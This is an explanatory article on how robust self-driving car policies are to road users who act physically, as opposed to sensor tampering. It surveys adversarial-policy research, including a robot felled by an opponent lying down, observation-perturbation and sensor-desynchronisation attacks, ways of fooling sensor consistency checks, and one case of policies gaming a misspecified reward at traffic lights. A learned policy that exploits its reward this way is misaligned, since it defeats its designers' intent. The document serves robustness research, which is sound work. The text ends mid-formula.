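# Robustness of self-driving cars to road users who act on the scene rather than on the sensors

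## How self-driving cars sense, predict and learn to drive

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. SAE International, an engineering society that sets standards for the car industry, grades such systems from 0 to 5. At level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a person watches the road, ready to take over. At level 4, it drives without supervision, but only in certain conditions. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, operates level 4 robotaxis. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), sold in private cars, needs an attentive driver.

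Self-driving cars share the street with people who have no access to their software. A pedestrian can step off the kerb, a driver can brake or cut in, or somebody can leave a box in the lane. These events are real, and the car's sensors report them correctly. A car is robust to them if it keeps driving safely, without stopping for good, even when people do things its designers never expected or deliberately try to make it fail. How hard this is depends on how the software turns sensor readings into steering, and on how it learned to do so.

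### One moment of driving

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) past a row of parked vehicles when a woman steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead.

Several kinds of sensor detect her. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures shape and distance with laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) compares their strengths and weaknesses. Cameras are cheap, but distance has to be estimated from their images. Lidar is accurate but works less well in bad weather, while radar works in bad weather but gives a poor image. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for using all three, with a detailed map as another input. Other companies rely mainly on cameras.

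Perception turns the sensor readings into a description of the street, such as a pedestrian's position and speed, a stationary van and the edges of the lane. Prediction then estimates how everything in the scene will move over the next few seconds. The pedestrian may keep walking, or she may stop at the corner of the van and wait. The sensor data can't determine which she will do, because she may not have decided yet.

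Planning has to choose a path and a speed anyway. Braking steadily at 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres to stop (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). Ignoring delays in the computer and the brakes, that leaves another 12.5 metres, or 1.25 seconds, in which the car can keep observing before it has to brake. Every tenth of a second spent on a wrong prediction uses up a metre of that margin. Control, the last step, converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

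A modular system handles these steps with separate models. An end-to-end network merges them, turning camera images into a trajectory or a set of commands, and training adjusts the whole network to improve the final driving. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, drew this contrast between Tesla and most of its competitors. Perception and prediction still happen in an end-to-end network, but only as internal numbers that no engineer labelled. When a modular car fails, engineers can check whether it failed to detect the woman or predicted that she would stand still, but they may be unable to tell in a pure end-to-end car.

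This is Waymo's objection to the pure form, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports a similar warning from the company about its competitors. Waymo's own design is somewhere in between. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals pass through the network end to end, but the network also produces explicit representations of objects and road elements. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it.

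### Learning from reward

The older way to train a driving network is imitation, in which engineers fit the network to recordings of human driving so that it reproduces what the human did in each situation. This method is stable and scales, but careful drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. A small mistake can put the car in a situation that no recording covers, where the next mistake is likely to be larger.

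Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a score instead of human examples. Its terms are easiest to learn from a working system, and *DriveZero* (Xiaomi EV's L3 team, 2026) describes one in unusual detail. The part that learns by reinforcement is a driving program called DriveRL.

The *state* is everything in the simulated street at one instant, including the woman behind the van. The *observation* is the part of the state that the program receives: the car's own motion, up to 96 other road users, the nearby map, the traffic lights, and two points marking where the car should go next. It includes the current frame and the previous four for each road user, at five frames a second, so DriveRL works from the last 0.8 seconds of each one's movement. The *action* is two numbers: how fast to change the acceleration and how fast to change the steering angle. The *policy*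 is the learned rule for turning an observation into an action, here a neural network with 5.7 million adjustable weights.

After every step the simulator hands back a *reward*. DriveRL's has this form:

r = h + (1 − d) · (g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

Here h is a penalty for a hard safety event, and d equals 1 if such an event has just ended the run and 0 otherwise. The car receives the bonus g once, when it reaches its goal. The six q's are scores between 0 and 1 for safety, compliance with rules and comfort. They are multiplied together, so a zero on any one makes the product zero for that step, and a smooth ride cannot make up for a dangerous moment. The 110 is the number of steps in a 22-second run.

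Training aims to maximise the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less. DriveRL discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward five seconds away counts about 78 per cent as much as an immediate one. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), runs the policy many times, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the policy. The Xiaomi team ran 196,608 simulated worlds in parallel for about 21 hours. If every update used a full run in every world, training took about 50 billion steps, equivalent to more than three centuries of driving.

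Such a policy learns to maximize the reward its designers specified, which may differ from the one they intended. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on the map of a real city and traced part of the policies' shortfall on benchmarks to two such differences. The policies collected reward at traffic lights in ways the designers did not intend, and the reward included no incentive to stop at stop signs.

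After a developer releases a version, its weights usually stay fixed until the next update, and the policy is called *frozen*. During evaluation, DriveRL also stops exploring at random and always takes the most likely action under its policy. The same observation therefore produces the same command each time, which makes failures easier to reproduce, both for engineers and for anyone else.

### Who moves the other cars

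The behavior of other traffic in a simulation determines what the driving policy can learn about people. The simplest choice is log replay, in which every other road user repeats its recorded movements. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video, because the surrounding cars move but do not react to the self-driving car. If the self-driving car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may drive straight through it.

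Some recorded road users appear only partway through a scene, and by then the simulated car may be somewhere the original car never went. The Xiaomi team's simulator therefore adds such a road user only if the simulated car is still within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of its recorded pose, and if the added road user would not immediately collide with anyone.

In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next, but other road users may not respond to them. nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded city driving, moves the car according to its own commands in both of its modes. In the "non-reactive" mode, the other road users replay the log. In the "reactive" mode, a simple formula called the intelligent driver model adjusts the speed of other vehicles to the gap in front of them. On nuPlan's main validation set, a car that merely repeats what the human driver did scores 93.5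 out of 100 against replayed traffic but 80.3 against reactive traffic, only because the other vehicles now respond.

In self-play, the policy drives the other vehicles too. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it as a setup in which every agent draws its action from one shared policy, based on its own observation. This helps because the traffic improves along with the learner. *TerraZero* (2026), on self-play in generated road scenes, describes this as an automatic curriculum, the principle behind well-known results in the board game Go and the video game Dota. More competent copies of the policy create harder situations, so nobody has to script them.

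However, copies of a policy may not drive like people. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to putting self-play policies on real roads, and rewards the policy for moves that are likely under a model of human driving. Another remedy is to vary the simulated drivers. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) gives each one a random set of weights on collision, comfort and other goals, so that the same policy can drive one car cautiously and another aggressively. Even the aggressive copies are only trying to complete their own trips, and none gains by making another car crash, so whether such training protects a car against people who want it to fail is a separate question.

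Training simulations often model pedestrians the least realistically of all road users. In DriveRL's published training set-up, other vehicles could respond to the car, but pedestrians were on log replay, which means they repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did.

### Where reinforcement learning stands in 2026

Large-scale self-play is now an established line of research, and most of the work takes Gigaflow as its reference point. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented Gigaflow in 2025 as evidence that robust driving can emerge from self-play with no human examples. It used synthetic maps and gave its policies clean lists of objects and road lines, which a car that drives from camera images does not start with.

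To close that gap, Rowe and colleagues first trained a small teacher policy by self-play on object lists, because reinforcement learning directly from images would have taken too much computing, with each of billions of steps passing through a large network. A larger, image-based student then drove every vehicle in a crudely rendered world of boxes and strips, and learned to match the trajectories the teacher would have chosen in the same situations. Finally, they adapted only the perception part of the student to real camera images.

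They tested the student in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator reconstructed from real street recordings. The student averaged 38.5 points, against 35.7 for the same kind of planner trained on human trajectories. Self-play gave the higher average, but on the hardest of the four difficulty levels, which matters most for robustness, the planner trained on human trajectories scored 32.5 and the student 21.6.

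*DriveZero* similarly trains a camera-only student on trajectories from its teacher, DriveRL. A version with extra simulated scenes reached 46.6 on HUGSIM. By default, DriveRL controls only one car in training, so self-play contributed little to these benchmark results. The Xiaomi team found only a small gain from self-play on nuPlan, which they attributed to the benchmark's formula-driven traffic not rewarding cars that handle interaction well.

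The same team ran DriveRL, a policy trained with self-play, on a small fleet in real traffic, including a crowded urban street. DriveRL was the teacher, which received objects and lane lines from separate detection and mapping modules, not the camera-only network behind the headline benchmark results. *DriveZero* includes a demonstration video of the trial but reports no mileage or count of human interventions, so it shows that the policy can drive outside a simulator but gives little evidence of how often it fails there.

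Companies with cars in public service also report using reinforcement learning, but in much less detail. Waymo states that its driving software is trained in simulation, where it receives rewards or penalties for its actions, and that a second loop feeds it improved versions of poor driving from real trips. Waymo does not say how much of the final behaviour comes from reward rather than recorded driving. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a later, more elaborate simulator that uses a generative model to produce artificial camera and lidar data. In one example, the car evades a vehicle going the wrong way.

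Tesla's release notes for version 14.3 of its supervised system, which Electrek reproduced, list an upgrade to the "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training, which implies that there are other stages. Tesla's cars still run one end-to-end network. The techAU article *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* quotes Tesla as saying that it upgraded every part of this network for version 15.

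Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, comes closest to the research on self-play. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a training framework called Artificial Community Intelligence, which puts simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on maps of real roads and can generate billions of hours of driving overnight. The chief executive called it "fully productized", according to TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, but the company has not linked it to specific cars on the road.

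These statements support the conclusion that reward-based training has shaped some of the software now on public streets, but not the stronger claim that cars in public service drive by a policy learned purely through self-play.

### Three ways to reach the car

An outsider who wants to influence any of these cars, however it learned to drive, has three routes.

One way to attack a self-driving car is to break into its software and change the pixels of a camera image after the camera records it and before the network processes it. Much of the research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to make a network err, began with this kind of digital access. Cao and colleagues argue that a threat to real driving must also work in the physical world, as light, distance and viewing angle change, and against several sensors at once.

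Another route is to interfere with a sensor or with what the software recognises in its data. Cao and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Petit and co-workers used bright light to "blind" a camera. Other examples are aiming a laser at a lidar unit and projecting an image onto the road that the software takes for a solid object. Altering a traffic sign also counts because, although the camera records the altered sign accurately, the aim is to make the software misread it.

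The remaining way to influence the car is through behavior in the street. For example, a driver might brake sharply in front of it, or the woman by the van might step into the lane and stay there. The sensors detect these actions correctly, so if the car fails, the fault lies in its prediction or planning. Placed objects also count, provided the sensors detect them accurately. A car that correctly detects a traffic cone in an odd place still has to decide how to respond. An object built to be invisible to lidar would be sensor interference.

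Acting in the street takes no special equipment or technical knowledge, and a more accurate sensor does not prevent it, because the sensor only measures the behaviour more accurately. It is also the most limited of the routes. The woman by the van directly controls only one part of DriveRL's observation, her own entry in a list of up to 96 road users, and she can change it only as fast as she can move.

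## What other road users can and cannot change in the car's inputs

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do and know. The two-player *Markov game*, from game theory, is a suitable one for people in the street. Two agents act in a shared world, their combined actions move it from one state to the next, and each agent collects its own rewards. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this model in *Adversarial Policies* to study attacks on policies trained by reinforcement learning, partly because of its relevance to driving. They argued that pedestrians and other drivers affect a car's camera image but cannot alter a chosen pixel or delete a building.

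### Choosing an action or editing the observation

Take the woman behind the van again. The street is in state s, and the sensors and perception software turn it into the car's observation, o = O(s). The policy π picks the car's action from that observation, a_car = π(o). In the same instant the woman picks an action of her own, a_ped, from the things a human body can do in that state. The transition function T, which covers both mechanics and everyone else's reactions, gives the probability of each possible next state, and the world draws one:

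s′ ~ T(s, a_ped, a_car)

The car's next observation is then o′ = O(s′). The woman's choice enters these formulas only as a_ped. She can't pick s′, because the car's action and the laws of motion help determine it, or o′, because the sensors compute it from the street's actual state.

If the car's policy is frozen, as released versions usually are, the problem becomes easier for anyone who wants it to fail. The attacker can treat the car as part of the scenery, with the policy folded into the transition function:

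T_ped(s, a_ped) = T(s, a_ped, π(O(s)))

Only the attacker is still learning, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for its best behaviour. The attacker needs to observe how the car responds, but doesn't need the network's weights. Gleave and colleagues place no limit on these observations. That assumption is unrealistic for a pedestrian, who cannot rehearse millions of times against a robotaxi, but it fits a developer testing its own software rather well.

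Most research on attacking learned policies uses a different model. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) gives a compact version:

a_car = π(o + δ), where each entry of δ lies between −ε and +ε
s′ ~ P(s, a_car)

Here the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the observation before it reaches the policy. The function P updates the physical state from the car's action alone, so the woman may still be behind the van while the policy receives numbers that place her somewhere else. The limit ε keeps each perturbation small.

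Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, distinguish "Attacking-on-States", which edits the car's observations, from "Attacking-by-Policy", which controls other vehicles. They chose the second for testing driving software because edited observations may be too noisy to occur in practice, whereas vehicles limited to a fixed set of driving actions produce situations that could arise on a road. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a family of attacks on the dynamics, in which the adversary changes the transition function itself. From the car's perspective, a hostile pedestrian is a narrow case of this, because she is part of the environment and can change how it evolves only through her own physical movement.

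### Thirty centimetres per frame

Suppose the car processes 10 frames a second and the woman can run at 3 metres per second. Between two frames she moves at most 0.3 metres, and less if she starts from a standstill. DriveRL, the Xiaomi policy, receives 5 frames a second, so she can move up to 0.6 metres between its frames. Someone who could edit the data freely could put her in front of the bumper in one frame, return her to the pavement in the next, and then remove her.

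However, the distance she can move grows with time. The car in the earlier example had 1.25 seconds before it needed to brake, and in that time she can cover 3.75 metres, more than the width of many traffic lanes. So although a limit on her speed makes her path continuous, it does not keep her out of the car's way.

Published attacks on the input could move objects anywhere but rarely do. They usually keep changes within a small limit, ε, partly to make the tampering hard to detect. A road user could not produce these small changes either, but for a different reason. For example, in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate human driving at intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, and ran them on a real Audi Q8 without letting them steer it. Each model received 97 numbers: four for the car's own motion,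 three for its position in the lane and the lane's curvature, eight for each of the ten nearest road users, and ten flags showing which of those ten entries held a real object.

The attack could shift each of the 97 inputs by up to 0.05 in its raw units. For a position in metres, this is 5 centimetres, a sixth of the distance the woman can move in a frame. But the attack also shifted the car's own speed, the flags and the curvature of the lane. If curvature is in its usual unit, one over metres, a shift of 0.05 turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 metres, which no pedestrian can do. The models' predicted paths were almost exact without the attack, but with its strongest version, the end of a path covering the next 20 frames was off by as much as 8 metres.

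An attacker who tampers slightly with the car's inputs can change many of them, including those that describe the road and the car itself. Another road user can directly change only a few inputs, but can change them a lot over a second or two.

### What physics rules out and what it leaves

A person's path is continuous, so a pedestrian cannot jump from one pavement to the other between frames. Solid objects also persist. A parked van may drive off or disappear behind a bus, but it cannot vanish while it is in the sensors' view.

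A road user also cannot make truthful sensors contradict each other. A driving system normally treats its camera image and its other readings as simultaneous if their time stamps differ by less than a set tolerance, and it does not check whether their contents agree. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, studied an attack that creates a contradiction by replacing one stream, either the camera image or the numerical data on the car's motion and planned route, with a genuine reading from some frames earlier. Each stream looks normal by itself, but together they describe a scene that never occurred. At 10 metres per second, an image half a second old shows the road from 5 metres further back.

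In the driving simulator CARLA, this attack's collision rate against a PPO-trained policy was more than double that of the strongest earlier method, with 17.8 per cent fewer attempts. The policy depended heavily on agreement between its inputs. The woman by the van cannot disturb that agreement, because she is in one place and all the sensors detect her there.

Finally, someone who acts on the scene physically cannot attack from a distance, whereas someone who tampers with data may be in another country and may reach many cars at once. Acting on the scene means being in the street, in view of the car's cameras and often close enough to be hit. This deters many people, though it deters drivers of heavy vehicles less than it deters pedestrians.

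Road users can still change their pose and timing, block the car's view and create rare combinations of circumstances. How much a pose matters depends on the car's design. Mohan and colleagues' list gives each road user's position, heading, speed, length, width, type and distance. Crouching or waving hardly changes these values unless it causes the perception software to misjudge the person's size or type. An end-to-end network that works from camera images receives the whole posture, so the same person controls far more of its input.

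Road users can change how much room a car has to stop by changing when they make an ordinary movement. A pedestrian who steps into the road 25 metres ahead of a car leaves it room to stop, but the same step at 10 metres may not. People and vehicles also block the car's view, so one road user can determine when the car first observes another.

Rare combinations of road users can have effects that none of them intended. In Mohan and colleagues' set-up, the input holds only the ten nearest road users within 60 metres, sorted by distance. Ten people waiting on the pavement would fill the list and displace a car approaching from further away, even though nobody had tampered with the data. DriveRL's list of up to 96 makes this much less likely. Road users also react to each other, which adds to the possible combinations. A pedestrian who steps out may cause a cyclist to swerve, and the car then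 observes both movements accurately.

### Why sensor checks find nothing wrong

Engineers have developed many defences against false sensor data. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, lists consistency checks between sensors, redundant sensors of different types, and detectors for readings that don't fit those nearby in time or space. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on car sensors, cites ADoPT, which tests whether lidar points are consistent over time, and SAVIOR, which relies on physical invariants, relationships that a vehicle's readings must satisfy under the laws of motion.

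All these methods work only when there is a contradiction to detect. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a check for cars that exchange radio messages about their positions. The check compares each message with the receiving car's own lidar and radar measurements, and the paper states that it works only if the attacker cannot falsify both. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that attackers who know how two measurements should relate can often construct false data that fit the relationship.

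A person in the street automatically satisfies every such relationship. When the woman steps out, the camera, lidar and radar all place her in the lane, her position changes smoothly from frame to frame, and her speed matches her change of position. The check correctly passes because the readings are true.

Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, may detect a pedestrian earlier and measure her speed more accurately, giving the car more room to stop. But it cannot correct a driving policy that responds badly to an accurate position. A detector could be set to flag rare behaviour instead of inconsistent data, but the car must not then discard rare but real events, such as a child running after a ball, as errors.

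### Robots that lost to an opponent lying on the ground

Gleave and colleagues tested whether such limited influence is enough to defeat a strong policy in simulated contests between two robots. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shoot-out, and in *Sumo* each robot tries to stay standing longer than the other. Every robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. An opponent can therefore influence a robot's observations only by moving or making contact.

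The victims were policies that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim fixed and trained a new opponent against it with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training. The opponent received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training each opponent took about eight hours on four processor cores.

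Against the same runner in *You Shall Not Pass*, the new blocker won 86 per cent of its games, while the normal blocker, trained through self-play, won 47 per cent. The new blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues *masked* the runner by replacing the observed position of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. They left the rest of the policy unchanged.

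| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, from self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% at most |

Masking the runner's observations of its opponent made it do worse against the normal blocker, as one would expect from hiding useful information. Against the adversary, the masked runner won 99 per cent of the time. The adversary had been winning through the runner's accurate observations of its body, not by obstructing the runner.

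The table also shows a cycle in which no policy is strongest. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Self-play relies roughly on the assumption that a policy that beats stronger and stronger opponents is itself becoming stronger against everyone. Gleave suggests that the victims may be weak because this assumption fails, which is a reason to be cautious about driving policies whose developers rely on self-play for robustness.

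Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour would have confused the runner, which might never have met an opponent on the ground. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force and went limp. Both won less than 1 per cent of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and *Sumo*. In *Kick and Defend* these opponents won 30 to 50 per cent, so some of the adversary's success in that game may come from strangeness alone.

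Activity recorded inside the victims' networks is consistent with this. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the activity that a normal opponent produced, then used it to measure how probable the activity was under other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activity, but the random opponent's was only slightly more probable, and the random opponent almost never won outside the penalty game. Taking the victim far from its training data is evidently not enough to beat it, and the adversary's training had found particular unusual positions to which the victim responded badly.

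The adversary did less well when the rules limited its behaviour. A humanoid that falls over in *Sumo* loses at once, so the adversary could not lie down and instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games. The adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two victims, less than normal opponents did. People in traffic also have to avoid certain positions for their own safety, so this result may be a better guide to traffic than the runner's collapse.

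Gleave and colleagues also proposed that a policy is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the policy observes. They compared humanoid *Sumo*, where the opponent's joints account for 24 of the observed numbers, with a version for four-legged "ants", where they account for 15. The adversary won far less often against the ants. This supports the idea only weakly, because ants also differ from humanoids in other ways, most obviously in their number of legs.

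### A robot that froze when a person loitered

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) tested a much simpler case. A simulated robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human moved on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The human could not touch the robot or the boxes it needed. The robot observed the complete state without error, as about a dozen numbers giving the positions of both agents, the boxes and the cart, and how many boxes each agent held.

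The robot could earn up to 6 points for its deliveries, minus a small penalty for each time step. Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human who moved at random, and all five scored close to the maximum. They then trained three adversarial humans against each robot, solely to lower its score. Some robots' average scores fell by as much as 126 per cent. The drop can exceed 100 per cent because a robot that delivers nothing still loses points for each time step and ends below zero. In a typical failure, the human loitered near a corner of the map, and the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until time ran out.

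The human's position had no bearing on the task, so the best policy would have ignored it, but the trained networks had not learned to do so. Some adversaries also worked against robots they had not been trained against. One lowered the average score of another adversary's target by 6.05 points, so an attacker may be able to practise on a substitute robot.

During training, the human had moved one random step at a time and so rarely left its starting area. Lim and Soh repeated the training with a human that walked 5 to 15 steps in one direction before choosing another, which covered far more of the map. The effect disappeared, and average scores stayed between 5.27 and 5.60 against every adversary they tried.

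This complicates the explanation from dimensionality, because Lim and Soh's human controlled little more than two coordinates, far fewer than the *Sumo* ants, and still stopped the robot. The robot's training experience seems to have mattered more than how many numbers its opponent controlled. The robots were controlled by small networks trained for only 800,000 steps, so driving policies may well be more robust. But DriveRL trained among pedestrians who repeated their recorded movements, and careful people in ordinary recordings rarely stand in odd places for long.

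### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Robot *Sumo* is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has an equilibrium policy, which guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. An adversary that pushes a victim below this result has exposed a mistake, because the victim could have used a better policy. The runner only needed to ignore the blocker.

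Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games for their experiments partly because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game like driving. A car crossing a junction on green relies on the cross traffic to stop at red. If a driver runs the light at the wrong moment, the car may be hit even though its policy was the best available, and a policy that never relied on anyone might never cross. A collision in the street is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the policy than a fall in a simulated sumo match.

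Road users also have different interests from the blocker, which lost nothing by lying on the ground. A crash is bad for both sides. Most road users want to get home safely, and even those who enjoy provoking a robotaxi usually want to avoid injury.

Unlike a car, a humanoid robot has to balance, and a badly chosen movement can quickly make it fall. A car is stable on four wheels and can respond fairly safely to many confusing situations by slowing down. It is therefore probably less likely to fail suddenly and more likely to stop needlessly, much as Lim and Soh's robot froze. However, a car cannot use the remedy that worked for the runner, because a car that ignores a woman in its lane will hit her.

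The result that does carry over is that a policy's good average against the traffic used in training or testing sets no limit on how badly it may do against somebody who searches for its weak points. Gleave and colleagues' victims performed well against normal, random and limp opponents, but those games did not reveal that an opponent lying on the ground could beat them. Liu and colleagues, among others, have found failures in simulated driving policies by searching for weak points.

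### Driving studies that still edit the observation

Much recent work on robust reinforcement learning for cars still lets the adversary change the car's input directly. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that the adversary can change only the driving policy's observations. It tests a left turn across oncoming traffic in SUMO, a traffic simulator. In most cases, an average of three well-timed changes caused collisions in more than 90 per cent of runs.

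*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same manoeuvre. The policy receives the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. The adversary may alter all of these values. A standard PPO policy had no collisions without interference, but it crashed in 59 per cent of runs when the adversary could change each value by up to 0.01, and in 99 per cent when it could change each by up to 0.05. Training against the adversary reduced the crash rate for changes of up to 0.05 to 13 per cent.

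In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the adversary edits the 26 numbers the driving policy receives. Wei and colleagues call this contest a Markov game, so that term alone doesn't show that an adversary acts on the scene. They let the adversary interfere at no more than 5 of up to 30 steps because they consider real dangers to be concentrated in a few critical moments. At the smallest perturbation tested, the policy they trained crashed in 3.7 per cent of runs, compared with 82 per cent for standard PPO. At the largest, it crashed in 39 per cent. Without interference, it drove about 15 per cent more slowly than PPO.

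These experiments measure how a policy copes with corrupted data and, perhaps, with errors in perception. They do not show that another driver could cause 99 per cent of left turns to end in a crash, since no driver can alter the car's reading of its own speed or shift six vehicles at once. A collision rate of 3.7 per cent under tampering also does not show that the policy can cope with an oncoming driver who suddenly accelerates. The surrounding vehicles in these simulations follow SUMO's built-in driving rules, and none is programmed to cause a collision.

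The two threats can call for opposite responses. When someone has tampered with the input, the car should do what it would have done on the original observation, which was correct. The last two training methods encourage this by penalising a policy for acting differently on the clean and the altered observation. But when a person acts in the street, the altered observation is the correct one. The woman's first 30 centimetres out from behind the van change the input only slightly, yet the car should respond at once. A policy trained to disregard small changes might respond late, and a collision rate measured under tampering would not reveal the delay.

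Fan, Wei and colleagues prefer digital attacks because physical ones, among which they include manoeuvres by surrounding vehicles, are costly to carry out, depend on conditions and often do not generalise. This is a fair description of experiments on a test track, but in a simulator, steering another vehicle is no harder to arrange than editing a list of numbers. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses PPO, the same algorithm that many of the driving policies use, to train surrounding vehicles to make the car fail. Liu and colleagues limit their adversarial vehicles to five ordinary actions: speeding up, slowing down, changing lane to the left or right, and carrying on as before.

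## Choosing the behaviour the car must withstand

A heavy lorry can ram any car from behind, however well the car drives, so no car can pass a test that allows other road users every physically possible movement. Behzadan and Munir trained a simulated vehicle to crash into others and did not restrict how it drove. In their examples, it approached from behind at high speed. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) object that the target could hardly have avoided such a crash and that the attacker would be at fault, so the crash does not necessarily reveal a weakness in the target's policy.

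A car built to withstand every possible movement would also be too slow to be of much use. Suppose the woman from the earlier example is standing on the pavement, 1.5 metres from the car's path. Running at 3 m/s, she could be in front of the car in half a second. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² and must stop in that time, it can pass her at no more than 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h. It would have to pass everyone else on the pavement just as slowly.

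Developers therefore have to choose a narrower set of behaviours. They can limit it to what is physically possible for a vehicle or a person, to what people can do without endangering themselves, to what traffic law permits, or to what people are likely to do. In principle each limit is narrower than the one before, but the rules engineers write do not strictly follow this pattern.

A single manoeuvre shows the differences. A self-driving car is driving on a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A driver ahead in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s, moves into the car's lane at a lateral speed of 1 m/s, taking 3.5 seconds to cross a lane width of 3.5 metres. If neither vehicle changes speed, the gap between them shrinks from 37.5 metres to 20 metres in that time.

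### What a vehicle or a body can do

Engineers write the physical limit as ranges for speed, acceleration and steering. The cut-in is well within these ranges, because good tyres on a dry road can accelerate a car at up to about 9.8 m/s² in any direction. In principle, that is enough to cross the lane in 1.2 seconds, with the lateral speed peaking near 6 m/s. The limit also allows a driver to leave no gap and swerve into the side of the self-driving car. If the ranges are right, the physical limit wrongly excludes almost nothing, but it allows many collisions that no driving policy could prevent.

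Kuutti and colleagues narrowed the ranges and had the adversary drive the lead car on a straight motorway. The policy under test followed, aiming to stay 2 seconds behind. The lead car's acceleration had to stay between −6 and 2 m/s², and its speed within one of four ranges. They tested one policy trained by imitation and one trained by reinforcement learning. For each policy and speed range, they trained five adversaries, each over 2,500 runs of up to five minutes. The table gives the average number of collisions per adversary.

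| Speeds allowed to the lead car | Imitation policy | Reinforcement learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

Neither policy had crashed in ten hours of conventional testing behind scripted lead cars. The imitation policy looked safer in those tests because it stayed at least 1.7 seconds behind the lead car, while the other policy came as close as 1.1 seconds. Tests with the adversaries showed that the imitation policy kept accelerating whenever it was more than 2 seconds behind, even if the lead car was already braking.

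The choice of range also determined whether the reinforcement learning policy had any collisions. It had none while the lead car stayed at or below 30 m/s, the highest speed in the policy's training, and a few once the lead car could reach 35 m/s. However, the counts do not measure how dangerous each range is. The adversaries caused fewer collisions with the imitation policy in the range from 12 to 35 m/s than in the range from 12 to 30 m/s, even though the wider range includes everything in the narrower one, so their search must have missed some collisions.

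### What people can do without endangering themselves

Most drivers who cut in do not want the car behind to hit them, so they leave it room to brake. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, turned this into a rule for a simulated adversary, though their stated reason was to give the tested car time to react. The rule uses a safe distance:

d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²) / 2b + v_f · τ + d_min

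Here v_f is the speed of the following car and v_l is the speed of the leading car. Both can brake at b = 5 m/s², the follower reacts after τ = 0.2 seconds, and d_min = 5 metres is the smallest acceptable gap. If the leader brakes to a standstill, a follower at this distance can stop 5 metres behind it. For the cut-in, the three terms are 22.5, 5 and 5 metres, for a total of 32.5 metres.

Humeniuk and colleagues wrote their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. The rule for cut-ins is:

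◇[0, T_c] (cut-in ∧ unsafe)

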